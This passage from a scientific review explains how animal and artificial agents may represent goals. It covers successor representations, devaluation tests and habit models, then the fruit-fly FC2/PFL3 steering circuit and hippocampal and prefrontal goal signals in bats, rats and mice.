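Let $T$ be a matrix whose entries give the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step, under the agent's present policy. Let $\gamma$ be the discount for each step of delay, 0.9 in the earlier maze. The expected visits after one step are $\gamma T$, after two steps $\gamma^2 T^2$, and so on. Adding them up gives

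$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and counts the present state as one visit. If $R$ is a list of the reward in each state, the value of every state is

$$V = MR$$

The value of a state is the sum of the rewards in the places the agent expects to reach, each multiplied by how much the agent expects to be there. *Reward Bases* (2024) points out that an agent that has stored $M$ can easily compute correct new values after any change to the rewards.

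Take a maze with two arms. On the left, an entrance leads to a passage and the passage to a box of pellets. On the right, an entrance leads to a passage and then to a box of seeds. Pellets are worth 1 and seeds 0.5. There is no reward anywhere else, so only the columns of $M$ for the two boxes affect the values:

| From | Predicted visits to pellet box | Predicted visits to seed box | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
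| Left entrance | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Left passage | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right entrance | 0 | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| Right passage | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The rat goes left. The experimenter then makes the pellets disgusting while the rat is in its home cage, so their entry in $R$ falls to 0. The value of the left entrance becomes 0.81 × 0 + 0 × 0.5 = 0, and the right entrance is still worth 0.405. On its next visit, the rat goes right. It has passed the devaluation test without searching a tree, whereas a model-free rat would still have 0.81 stored for the left entrance.

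Suppose instead that the pellets keep their worth, but the experimenter swaps the paths, so that the left passage leads to the seeds and the right passage to the pellets. The rat discovers this by starting in the passages, never at the entrances. It corrects its predictions with a rule much like the one for model-free values. After moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, it updates its predicted visits to each state $j$:

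$$M_{\text{new}}(s,j) = M_{\text{old}}(s,j) + \alpha\,\big(1_{s=j} + 0.9\,M(s',j) - M_{\text{old}}(s,j)\big)$$

Here $1_{s=j}$ is 1 if $j$ is the state the rat has just exited and 0 otherwise. The rule changes only that state's row. The passage rows soon become correct, but the entrance rows still predict pellets on the left and seeds on the right. When the rat is back at the entrances, it goes left and ends up with seeds. A model-based rat would chain together what it knows about each step and go right.

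One full run through the left arm does not correct this. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the predicted number of visits to each box from the left entrance is now 0.405, so that entrance's value is 0.6075, still above the 0.405 stored for the right. More runs on the left bring its value down towards 0.405 but never below it, so the rat will find the pellets again only if it happens to try the right arm.

The successor representation could also explain latent learning. Tolman and Honzik's unfed rats could have learned $M$ by wandering through the maze, then learned $R$ from the first meal. Because $M$ depends on the policy, what the rats learned should depend on how they wandered. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) bases its model of latent learning on this dependence.

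### Testing the asymmetry in people

Most older evidence for planning can't distinguish a planner from an agent with a successor representation, because both adapt when an outcome's reward changes. In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues compared changes in reward with changes in path.

The analysis included 58 people, who watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward, and said which starting picture they preferred. They then watched the sequences again without the starting pictures. In some games, the rewards had changed places. In others, the second picture of each sequence now led to the last picture of the other sequence. Either change made the other starting picture the better one, and people had to work this out from the later pictures alone.

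People changed their preferences more when the rewards had moved than when the paths had. A pure planner should adjust equally well to both changes, and a purely model-free learner should adjust to neither. But people still changed their preferences after the paths moved, far more than in control games where nothing changed, and an agent with only a successor representation would not have adjusted to the new paths at all. People also took longer to answer after a change of path. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored predictions with some planning, which takes time.

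A second experiment, with 88 people who moved through the rooms of a castle, included a condition to check whether people simply find new paths harder to learn than new rewards. The paths stayed the same, but a large reward appeared in an end room that people could already reach and had learned not to choose. An agent with a successor representation fails here too, because its predictions from the first room assume it will make its old choices in later rooms. People changed their first move less often in this condition than when a change in reward didn't affect those later choices, and about as often as when the paths changed. So difficulty with learning new paths can't explain the result.

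This is good evidence that people store something between finished values and full plans. It is less certain that they store $M$ itself. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024), for example, models the same task with a neural network that draws on memories of particular episodes.

### Is the reward list a goal?

$R$ is the natural place to look for a goal in a successor agent. It is separate from the agent's knowledge of the maze and does not depend on where the agent is. Changing one entry can redirect the agent at once, in a way that anyone who knows $M$ can predict. If only one entry is above zero, $R$ sets the agent's target much as the dial on a thermostat sets the target temperature.

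When there are several rewards, $R$ alone does not determine which one the rat will pursue. If the rat starts one step from the seeds and eight steps from the pellets, the seeds are worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to it and the pellets $0.9^8$ = 0.43, so it goes for the seeds. From the entrances it went for the pellets, although $R$ was the same. $R$ is therefore closer to a list of preferences than to a goal, and an agent that commits to one outcome needs some further state to record which.

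$R$ may also be hard to find in a brain. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) shows that ordinary model-free learning can produce seemingly model-based choices if its input is a row of $M$ rather than just the present state. Such a system stores what it learns about rewards in the strengths of its connections, so a recording of neurons firing would pick up the predicted places and the total value, but not necessarily $R$.

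### Model-based behaviour from model-free training

The rule that trains an agent also doesn't determine how the trained agent works. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a recurrent neural network, whose activity carries over from one moment to the next, on many rounds of a two-step task. The training was model-free and strengthened whatever led to more reward than expected. At each step, the network's input included its last action and reward.

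Wang and colleagues then froze the connections to prevent further training. The network still adapted to each new round because its activity carried information about recent choices and wins. After a rare transition and a win, it tended to switch its first choice, as a planner would. Its prediction errors also reflected the structure of the task, much like the striatal signal in Daw and colleagues' scans. On this view, slow model-free learning through dopamine could shape a prefrontal network that then learns quickly in a different way.

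The experiment shows that model-free training can produce model-based behaviour, but not that the network predicts outcomes and compares them. If the odds linking symbols to screens never change during training, Akam's four-entry table would do nearly as well, and a recurrent network could easily learn such a table. To find out whether the network predicts outcomes, researchers would have to examine its activity, as they have since done with game-playing agents that seem to plan.

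### Habits without values

The other half of the usual scheme, which treats habits as model-free values, is also open to doubt. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) revives an older idea that doing something in a situation makes an animal more likely to do it there again, regardless of the outcome.

In a simple version, each action has a strength $H$ between 0 and 1. Taking the action moves its strength closer to 1, and the strengths of the alternatives decline:

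$$H_{\text{new}} = H_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(1 - H_{\text{old}})$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the strength reaches 0.65 after ten presses in a row and more than 0.99 after fifty. Food does not appear in the equation, so neither devaluing it nor giving it without a press can change $H$. Food matters only at the start, because a goal-directed system has to make the rat press often enough for the habit to grow. In Miller and colleagues' model, goal-directed control weakens when the animal experiences little relation between pressing and food, which is how they explain the effect of interval schedules.

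The model also explains why people and animals tend to repeat their choices even when repeating brings no more reward. People in the original two-step experiment tended to choose the same first symbol again, apart from any effect of reward. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* also offers some indirect support, because it found no separate link between a person's model-free learning and their later sensitivity to devaluation, as one might expect to find if habits were model-free values.

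The stored-value and repetition accounts both predict that an overtrained rat will keep pressing for food it no longer wants. If one rat has pressed often for little food and another rarely for a lot, the stored-value account predicts a stronger tendency to press in the second rat, while the repetition account predicts it in the first.

### What behaviour can rule out

*Reward Bases* describes another mechanism, which lets an agent pass a devaluation test without a model of where its actions lead. The agent learns a separate model-free value for each type of reward, such as food and water, and adds these values together, weighting each by its current need for that reward. When the agent is full, the food values have zero weight, so it stops working for food.

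Three changes to the two-armed maze distinguish between most of the candidate explanations. In each case, the rat experiences the change away from the entrances and then makes its first choice at the entrances.

| What the agent stores | Pellets lose their worth | Pellets and seeds swap boxes | Passages swap destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of each action | Goes wrong | Goes wrong | Goes wrong |
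| One value for each action | Goes wrong | Goes wrong | Goes wrong |
| A value for each type of reward | Adapts | Goes wrong | Goes wrong |
| Successor representation | Adapts | Adapts | Goes wrong |
| Model of each step | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts |

A rat that adapts to all three changes must be relying on something beyond what the first four rows describe. Failure is less informative than success, because a rat that fails to adapt may just not have noticed the change.

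Even complete success doesn't show when the rat did the computation. An agent can replay remembered moves while it rests and use them to correct its stored values or predictions. When it returns to the maze, its choices look like a planner's even though it has nothing left to plan. A trained recurrent network might also adapt to every change of a kind it met in training. Success also doesn't show that the rat has a goal in the sense of the four tests, because a pure planner can compare the value of every route, take the best first step, and repeat this at the next junction without retaining a destination.

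Answering these questions requires evidence from inside the agent, and changing brain activity is more informative than recording it. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) used magnetic stimulation to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex in people. Disrupting the right side made their choices more model-free, while disrupting the left impaired model-based choice only in people with low working memory capacity. The right prefrontal cortex therefore contributes to model-based choice, which behaviour alone could not have established. But the stimulation changed how people chose, not what they were trying to get, so like the lesions in rats, it does not meet the stricter causal test.

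## What does a represented goal look like in a fly's brain?

Studies of the fruit fly *Drosophila* have met the strict causal test that lesion studies in rats and magnetic stimulation studies in people did not. Neuroscientists found neurons that signal the direction in which a fly is trying to walk, and when they changed the activity of these neurons, the flies walked in a different direction. They also know much of the wiring around these neurons, so they can explain how the signal steers the fly.

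A fly's heading is the direction it faces, and its goal direction is the direction it is trying to walk in. The two usually match, but an obstacle can briefly turn the fly off course, and it needs both angles to correct this. It has to store its goal direction relative to something outside itself, such as the sun, because "left" and "right" change meaning whenever it turns. Its legs, however, need a command to turn left or right. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a circuit that converts the stored goal into this command.

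The experiments examined menotaxis, in which a fly walks in a straight line at a fixed and seemingly arbitrary angle to a landmark. Each fly was held in place by its head and body and walked on a ball floating on air, inside a screen that showed one bright vertical bar. When the fly turned, the bar moved around it as the sun would. Flies kept to one direction for hundreds of body lengths while a microscope recorded neurons genetically modified to glow when active.

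Flies mainly use three types of neuron to steer towards a goal. All three are in the central complex, a navigation centre in the middle of the insect brain.

EPG cells signal the fly's heading. They form part of a ring attractor, a circuit arranged by direction whose activity settles into one localised bump. As the fly turns, the bump moves around the population of cells like a compass needle. In the computer model from *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (Goulard, Heinze and Webb, 2023), the bump persists when the landmark disappears, and signals about the fly's own turning keep it moving.

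FC2 cells signal the goal direction. They lie side by side in columns across a structure called the fan-shaped body. Their activity also forms a bump, whose position along the row stands for a direction.

The fly's 24 PFL3 cells receive both signals. Each cell sends its output to either the left or the right side of the brain, where it contacts neurons that control steering.

### Moving the scene and moving the goal

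When a fly walks steadily towards its goal, its heading and goal direction are the same, so you can't tell from a recording which one a neuron signals. To separate them, Mussells Pires and colleagues suddenly moved the bar 90 degrees to one side, held it there for two seconds and then gave the fly control of it again. To the fly, this looked as if its own body had been turned. The fly typically slowed down and turned back to its previous heading, which suggests its goal had not changed.

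The EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees, while the FC2 bump, on average, stayed where it was. The main analysis covered 14 jumps in 5 flies for EPG cells and 17 jumps in 7 flies for FC2 cells. These were only 7% of all jumps, because the researchers required, among other things, that the fly clearly return to its previous heading. A looser analysis of 59% of the jumps gave much the same result. The FC2 bump moved quickly at other times, so it didn't stay in place just because FC2 activity is slow to change.

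In the other decisive experiment, the researchers moved the FC2 bump themselves. They gave FC2 cells a light-sensitive channel and used a laser to activate two places in the fan-shaped body, about half its width apart, each in turn for 30 seconds. If position in this structure stands for direction, activating the two places should make a fly walk in roughly opposite directions.

The 16 flies adopted headings that differed by 166 degrees on average, close to the 173 degrees predicted from the exact laser positions. Ten control flies without the light-sensitive channel showed no such switch. The laser was less effective if a fly had been standing still beforehand, so the signal's effect depends on what the fly is doing.

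Activating one group of FC2 cells also reduced activity in the others, most strongly in those furthest away. This may help the fly keep to one direction when several are possible.

### How the circuit computes a turn

The wiring of the PFL3 cells converts two compass directions, the fly's heading and its goal, into a left or right turn. In the model used by Mussells Pires and colleagues, each column of the fan-shaped body has a preferred direction and contains two PFL3 cells, one projecting to each side of the brain. Both cells get the same goal signal, but their heading signals are shifted in opposite directions. In the wiring diagram from *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, the shift is about 90 degrees.

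A simplified model shows why this works. Let $h$ be the fly's heading and $g$ its goal direction, both measured clockwise from north, and let $\theta$ be a column's preferred direction. Each cell adds its heading and goal inputs and squares the sum:

$$\text{right cell} = [\cos(h + 90^\circ - \theta) + \cos(g - \theta)]^2$$

$$\text{left cell} = [\cos(h - 90^\circ - \theta) + \cos(g - \theta)]^2$$

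Now add up the cells on each side, over $N$ evenly spaced columns. Squaring a sum gives the square of each input plus twice their product. The squares come to the same total on both sides, $N$, so they cancel when one side is subtracted from the other. The products depend on how well the shifted heading matches the goal. On the right they add up to $N\cos(g - h - 90^\circ)$, which equals $N\sin(g - h)$, and on the left to $-N\sin(g - h)$. Therefore

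$$\text{right} - \text{left} = 2N\sin(g - h)$$

If the difference is positive, the fly turns right, and if it is negative, the fly turns left.

Suppose a fly faces north and wants to go 30 degrees east of north. With four columns, the calculation is:

| Column | Goal input | Heading input, right cell | Right output | Heading input, left cell | Left output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.87 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
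| East | 0.50 | 1 | 2.25 | −1 | 0.25 |
| South | −0.87 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| West | −0.50 | −1 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 6 | | 2 |

The difference is 4, which matches the formula (2 × 4 × sin 30° = 4), so the fly turns right. When it faces 30 degrees, the two sides balance and it stops turning. If it overshoots to 60 degrees, the difference becomes −4 and it turns back.

Squaring, or some other nonlinear step, is essential because if the cells only added their inputs, the total on each side would be zero whatever the goal. But squaring isn't realistic, because it makes a strongly inhibited cell fire as much as a strongly excited one. For example, the right cell in the west column, with an input of −1.5, has the same output as the cell in the east column, with an input of +1.5.

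Mussells Pires and colleagues instead fitted a function to recordings from PFL3 cells:

$$f(x) = a\log(1 + e^{b(x + c)})$$

This stays near zero for low inputs and rises smoothly for higher ones. In their model, $x$ is the heading input plus 0.63 times the goal input, so heading influences each cell more than the goal does. They took the preferred directions of all 24 cells from the wiring diagram, which gives an average shift of 67.5 degrees rather than 90. In the squared model, a smaller shift weakens the turning signal but leaves it a sine. The fitted model also produces a roughly sinusoidal signal, and its balance point matches the goal almost exactly.

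The model accounts for 95% of the variation in the cells' average responses to different headings and goals, but only about 30% of the variation in their firing from one fiftieth of a second to the next. The researchers attribute much of the rest to the randomness of individual spikes.

### Testing the comparison

The model predicts that a fly will turn toward the side with greater PFL3 activity. In recordings, activity rose on one side about a tenth of a second before the fly turned that way. Activating PFL3 cells on one side with a laser also made flies turn that way, whereas activating similar cells called PFL1 did not.

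Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) independently tested the same part of the circuit in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, using imaging, electrical recordings and chemically triggered activation of neurons in navigating flies. They found that the left PFL3 cells, the right PFL3 cells and a third group, PFL2, each receive a copy of the heading signal, with the copies about 120 degrees apart.

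PFL2 cells help with a weakness of the sine rule. When the goal is directly behind the fly, $\sin(180^\circ)$ is zero, so the fly gets no command to turn. According to Mussells Pires and colleagues, experiments by Westeinde and colleagues show that PFL2 activity makes a fly turn faster and walk forward more slowly when it faces well away from its goal. Both teams' results support the account of how the brain compares heading with goal. The evidence that FC2 cells supply the goal comes mainly from the scene-jump and laser experiments.

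Mussells Pires and colleagues also tried silencing PFL3 cells. Their genetic tools could silence only about 10 of the 24, and the rest could still steer a fly along many directions, so the researchers designed a task that required each fly to use six. Wind blew from one direction for 30 seconds, and the fly turned to face it. Then the wind stopped, the bar jumped by 180 degrees, and the fly had to find the old wind direction from memory.

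Flies with a toxin blocking the output of some PFL3 cells managed fewer of the six directions than flies with an inactive form of the toxin. Across the silencing experiments, flies lost between 0.55 and 1.33 directions, about what the model predicts when 7 to 17 cells stop working. The main comparison was run twice and gave a clear result overall. The differences were weaker with other genetic tools, and most were not statistically significant, so the silencing experiments support the model less strongly than the activation experiments do.

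In the same task, flies with silenced EPG cells could still turn into the wind while it blew, but they couldn't return to its direction afterwards. A fly can turn towards something it feels without comparing a compass with a remembered direction. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* reports that DNa02, a neuron that carries steering commands out of the brain, receives signals driven by smell and temperature as well as input from PFL3 cells. A turn alone therefore doesn't show whether a fly is following a stored goal.

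### Finding the way back to a smell

The scene-jump experiment doesn't rule out that the FC2 signal is a running average of the fly's recent headings, which would also stay put during a two-second jump. The laser experiment shows that FC2 activity steers the fly, but not that the fly's own FC2 signal can point in a direction the fly hasn't recently been heading.

In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the two directions differ. Hungry flies walked on a ball in the dark, with wind from a constant direction. The wind smelled of apple cider vinegar whenever a fly's virtual position was inside a corridor 50 millimetres wide.

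The flies in the corridor experiment followed one edge of the plume. They went in for about five seconds, turned out again, explored the clean air and came back. Outside, they had only the wind to orient by, which didn't indicate where the plume was. They still returned by shorter paths than simulated flies that took the same kinds of steps and turns in random order. This behavior differs from the usual account, in which an insect surges upwind when it smells food and searches when it loses the smell. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods*, a review by Steele, Lanz and Nagel (2023), describes the search of walking flies as having no particular direction.

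To test whether the flies remembered the way back, the researchers let them track the plume for ten minutes and then removed it while the flies were outside it, much like an extinction test. The flies kept heading in the direction that had previously brought them back to the plume, even when this took them hundreds of millimetres from where they had last smelled it. The researchers tested 12 flies with a plume parallel to the wind, 11 with one at 45 degrees to the wind and 6 with one at 90 degrees. Flies normally prefer to walk upwind, but those that had tracked the 90-degree plume had learned to return by walking downwind, so an upwind reflex can't explain the result.

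The flies seem to remember a direction but not a distance or a place. They didn't search around the spot where they had last encountered the smell. They could also follow a plume that jumped 20 millimetres further away each time they left it, because they only had to keep walking in the right direction until they reached it.

They update this memory as they go. In the model that Siliciano and colleagues fitted to the flies' paths, the memory is an arrow $m$, which changes each time the fly enters the plume:

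$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.73\,m_{\text{old}} + 0.44\,v$$

Here $v$ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction the fly is walking as it enters the plume. After three entries, the old memory has less than 40% of its original weight, so the plume's recent position matters most. Real flies learned even faster. Flies that had tracked a plume tilted one way rarely followed a second plume tilted the other way. They did much better after one training session in which walking in the new direction produced the smell, but training in the old direction did not help.

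In another experiment, the researchers replayed the sequence of smells a fly had just experienced, regardless of which way it was now walking. Its preference for the old return direction soon faded. This resembles contingency degradation, but it could have happened without the fly noticing that its actions no longer affected the smells. If each burst of smell adds the fly's current direction to its memory, random directions will gradually erase the old one.

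Siliciano and colleagues recorded EPG and FC2 cells together in six flies. Inside the plume and just after leaving it, the FC2 bump followed the fly's heading. Then the bump began to point towards the plume's edge while the fly was still walking in another direction, and the fly turned towards the edge several seconds later. A running average of recent headings would not shift towards the edge before the fly turned. Silencing either FC2 or EPG cells made flies return to the plume less often. The recordings cover few flies, but they agree with the laser experiment, in which flies also took time to turn towards a new goal.

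### The four tests

An observer can read FC2 activity but has to calibrate it for each fly. The same bump position can mean "keep the bar on the left" in one fly and "keep it behind" in another, because each fly's compass has its own offset from the outside world. This is a mild version of Rajcic and Søgaard's worry that a method for reading goals may not transfer between individuals. The problem is easy to solve here because FC2 and EPG cells share a frame of reference. Comparing their bumps shows which way a fly is trying to turn, and recording the EPG bump alongside the fly's actual heading gives the offset.

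An observer also has to know when FC2 activity represents a goal. Inside the plume, it follows the fly's heading, even though the fly presumably still remembers the way back. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the bump of FC2 activity drift while a fly's long-term direction seemed unchanged. They suggest that the goal may be stored elsewhere, perhaps in the strengths of connections to FC2 cells, and Siliciano and colleagues propose a similar store. FC2 activity would then represent only the goal the fly is currently using, and a recording of it would miss any others the fly has stored.

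The signal differs from heading both when the scene jumps and when the fly is about to return to the plume. The laser experiment meets the strict form of the causal test because the researchers predicted the angle between the two new headings. But they could not choose an absolute direction without first learning the fly's offset.

The evidence for flexibility is mixed. A fly corrects its course after a disturbance, follows a moving plume and learns a new return direction within a few encounters. But neither FC2 study changed how much the outcome was worth to the fly. Siliciano and colleagues starved their flies beforehand but did not test whether feeding them partway through would make them abandon the plume or change the FC2 signal.

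A direction of travel also doesn't specify what outcome the fly wants. The FC2 bump could be the same whether a fly was walking towards food, away from danger or at an arbitrary angle to the sun. Siliciano and colleagues similarly regard the vinegar smell as a signpost towards its source rather than the fly's ultimate goal. Goulard and colleagues show in their model how a fly could turn a goal direction into a goal location by keeping track of its own position, but a location doesn't specify what the fly wants there either.

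FC2 cells are therefore much like a thermostat's dial, except that the fly resets the dial itself, based on experience. Cells that carry information about smell and context into the fan-shaped body could help reset it, but these experiments don't show whether any of those cells represent food as something the fly wants.

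## How do mammalian brains represent goals?

Mammalian brains can represent more about a goal than its direction. Neuroscientists have found brain activity that represents a place out of sight, progress through a series of steps, and the value of an outcome. Much of this activity is in the hippocampus, which animals need to remember places, and in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The prefrontal cortex includes the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes.

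Most of the evidence comes from recording neurons and decoding their activity. A decoder is a statistical procedure that learns from some trials which pattern of activity goes with which goal, and then predicts the goal on other trials. If its predictions are accurate, the activity contains information about the goal. But the rest of the brain may not use that information, because the activity can reflect a decision already produced by other neurons. Testing whether the brain uses it requires changing the activity and measuring the effect on behavior, which most of the recording studies did not do.

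### The way to a place

Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular place, so together they represent where it is. Many studies have reported that place cells cluster around goals. However, *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* points out that the animals in those studies generally repeated the same paths, and the clustering has not appeared when animals had to keep planning new ones. Repeated paths make it hard to apply the test of distinctness, because place, movement and goal always occur together.

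Sarel, Finkelstein and colleagues (2017), in *Vectorial representation of spatial goals in the hippocampus of bats*, avoided this problem by letting fruit bats fly freely around a room before landing on a platform to eat banana and rest. The average flight covered 16 metres in a room less than 6 metres long, so the bats passed through the same places in many directions. The researchers recorded 309 neurons in three bats and compared each neuron's firing with the angle between the bat's course and the goal:

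$$\gamma = \alpha - \varphi$$

Here $\alpha$ is the direction from the bat to the goal and $\varphi$ is the direction the bat is flying, both measured clockwise from north. If the goal is due east and the bat is flying north, $\gamma$ is 90 degrees.

The firing of 58 neurons (19%) depended on this angle. Each fired most at a particular angle, most commonly when the goal was straight ahead. The firing of 49 neurons, including some of the same ones, depended on the bat's distance from the goal. Direction and distance together give the goal's location relative to the bat. Because $\gamma$ changes whenever the bat turns, the activity of the angle-sensitive neurons resembles the fly's steering signal more than its stored goal direction.

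For two of the bats, the researchers also hid the platform behind a curtain that blocked sight, smell and echolocation. Of 158 neurons, 43 were tuned to the direction of the platform while the bat could not see it, which suggests the tuning relied on memory. When the researchers moved the platform to the middle of the room, 27 of the 43 lost their tuning to the old location. In a few neurons, the tuning faded over 10 to 15 minutes, perhaps as a trace of the previous goal.

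The bat's signal is distinct, since Sarel and colleagues ruled out place and flight direction as explanations, and an observer could in principle decode the goal's location from it. It is also flexible when the goal moves. But the researchers did not vary the size of the reward, because landing to rest is itself rewarding for a flying bat. For the same reason, neurons that fired in the last two metres may have signalled an imminent reward rather than the distance to the goal. The researchers did not manipulate the neurons' activity, so they did not test whether it affects the bat's behaviour.

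People show a similar distance signal. In *Hippocampal and Retrosplenial Goal Distance Coding After Long-term Consolidation*, hippocampal activity tracked people's distance from a goal while they navigated to it, but not on control routes.

Ormond and O’Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, used the honeycomb maze, in which rats often can't head straight for the goal. The maze has 61 hexagonal platforms that move up and down. A rat waits on one platform until two neighbouring platforms rise, steps onto one of them, and repeats this until it reaches the goal platform, where it gets food. As it waits, it turns and looks around, so the researchers could record a cell's activity in one place while the rat faced many directions.

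Ormond and O'Keefe found that 142 of 456 place cells (31%) in five rats were tuned to the rat's direction relative to a particular point, which they call a convergence sink. An arrow drawn at each place in the maze can show which way the rat faces when a cell fires. For a cell that prefers its sink straight ahead, the arrows all point to the sink. The sinks were scattered around the maze and beyond it, but in four of the five rats they were densest near the goal. When combined across cells, the arrows converged close to the goal.

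Total firing was highest when the rat faced the goal and fell steadily as it turned away. This is enough information to solve the maze, because a rat could choose between two platforms by stepping in the direction with the higher firing rate, even if neither platform was directly toward the goal.

When the researchers moved the goal, the sinks gathered around the new one, mostly because different cells acquired sinks. But of the 28 cells that had a sink both before and after the move, 64% had one that shifted towards the new goal. Before wrong choices, the cells fired less in the direction of the goal, even when the next platforms had not yet risen. But the rats also spent more time looking away from the goal at these moments, so distraction might explain both the weaker signal and the mistake.

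*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same rats' activity on a much shorter timescale. The hippocampus has a rhythm of 6 to 12 cycles a second, called theta. Within each cycle, place cells fire in a sequence, or sweep, that traces a path away from the animal. The researchers decoded 137,651 sweeps and found that they tended to run towards the goal even when the rat was moving sideways or away from it.

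The sweeps pointed towards the goal more consistently before correct choices than before mistakes, after the researchers accounted for the rat's distance from the goal. The rats' behaviour in the last five seconds before a choice did not differ significantly between correct choices and mistakes, which makes distraction a less likely explanation. A sweep's direction also did not predict which way the rat would then face or move, so the sweeps are not just preparations for the next movement.

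Like the cells with sinks, the sweeps are readable, distinct and flexible about location, but these experiments didn't test whether altering the sweeps changes where the rat goes. In the computer model that Yu and colleagues built to reproduce the sweeps, the hippocampus receives the goal's direction as an input from outside. The real hippocampus may likewise compute the way to a goal that another brain area has selected.

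It is also unclear whether the hippocampus represents how good a goal is. *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals* reports that place cells did not reflect the goals' values. However, *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* reviews an experiment in which 15% of cells in the same region reflected which arm of a maze an animal chose and whether it found a reward there.

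### The next destination

The orbitofrontal cortex provides better evidence of a goal that the animal has chosen. In *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021) trained rats to run back and forth between two of the ten water wells on a 2-metre track. After at least six correct choices in a row, a different pair of wells began to supply water. The researchers recorded 68 to 328 neurons per session, in 18 sessions with four rats.

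While a rat drank at a well, its orbitofrontal activity represented that well. About a second before the rat set off, the activity began to represent the next well, and it continued to do so throughout the run. The wells that the rat ran past were much less evident in the activity. When the rat was about to run to a wrong well, a decoder trained only on correct trials identified that well as accurately as it identified the right ones. So the signal reflected where the rat was going rather than where the water was.

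The goal stayed readable during a run even though the firing of individual neurons changed a good deal. The activity of 100 neurons can be plotted as a point in a space with 100 dimensions, one for each neuron's firing rate. As the rat ran, this point moved along a path. Runs to different wells produced paths of similar shape that lay side by side, separated in a direction almost at right angles to the movement along them. A decoder can therefore use the direction separating the paths to identify the goal while the activity moves along a path.

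Basu and colleagues then disturbed the signal by using a laser, as in the fly experiments, to make neurons fire in the orbitofrontal cortex of three rats. They set the laser to a strength that did not affect the rats' movement. The rats made more mistakes when they received six seconds of pulses at the start of a run than when they received the same pulses as they began licking at a well. The rats had largely recovered by the next run, so they had not forgotten which wells to visit.

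This shows that orbitofrontal activity affects which well a rat chooses, especially while the goal signal is forming. But the laser disrupted the goal without targeting the neurons for a particular well or replacing the goal with another, so the experiment passes only the weaker form of the causal test. To pass the stricter form, the researchers would have to reproduce the pattern for a particular well and find that the rat ran there. The signal is readable and distinct, and it adapted when the wells changed. The rats were always thirsty, though, so the experiment can't show whether the signal would disappear if they stopped wanting water.

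### Progress through a task

Many goals are steps in a longer task. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues, 2024), mice collected water from four platforms in a three-by-three grid. They had to visit the four in a fixed order that looped back to the first. Each new task moved the rewards but kept the loop. Experienced mice had learned the loop itself as well as the places in it. On their first lap of a new task, they often went straight from the fourth reward to the first, before they had ever made that trip for a reward.

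Researchers recorded from the medial frontal cortex of seven mice and found that 74% of neurons were tuned to progress towards the next reward. One neuron might fire midway and another just before arrival, regardless of the trip's length or which platform came next. On its own, one of these *goal-progress cells* can therefore indicate how far through the trip the mouse is, but not where it is going.

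Some of these neurons also kept track of particular places. El-Gaby and colleagues propose that each such neuron has an anchor, such as getting a reward at platform 1, and fires either at the anchor or a fixed part of the loop later. Suppose one task has rewards at platforms 1, 9, 5 and 7, in that order, and another has them at 4, 8, 1 and 6. Four neurons with the same anchor would then fire at these platforms:

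| When the neuron fires | First task | Second task | Rewards until the mouse is back at platform 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the anchor | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| One reward later | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Two rewards later | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Three rewards later | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The neuron in the second row fires a fixed number of steps after platform 1, although its preferred place seems to change at random between tasks. In the proposed mechanism, activity passes from neuron to neuron around a ring as the mouse collects rewards. When the activity returns to the ring's starting point, or anchor, which here represents platform 1, it prompts the mouse to go back there. Other rings have other anchors, including points between rewards, so the activity across all the rings represents the whole route at any moment. To learn a new task with the same loop structure, the brain only has to start the rings in a different order.

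The recordings support this idea, though the effect is modest in individual neurons. The anchor that best explained a neuron's activity in some tasks correctly aligned its activity in another task 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. More impressively, the strength of a neuron's firing at its usual point in the loop helped predict whether the mouse would later return to the anchor, even after the researchers accounted for the mouse's choices on the previous ten laps. Neurons close together on a ring also tended to fire together while the mouse slept outside the maze.

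As a population, these neurons pass the tests for being readable and distinct, because their activity contains information about later destinations as well as the present place and movement. They are flexible about reward location, but every reward was the same water, so the experiment did not test flexibility about the outcome's value. Causal evidence is missing. El-Gaby and colleagues suggest activating the neurons of a chosen ring to see whether the mouse goes to its anchor tens of seconds later, which would be as strict a test as the laser experiment in flies.

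In *The medial prefrontal cortex is required for prospective navigation*, Lee, Cho and Jo (2026) report lesion evidence that animals need this region to navigate by anticipating what comes next. They tested animals in a water maze where the escape platform moved by the same angle around a circle on each trial.

### Outcomes and rules

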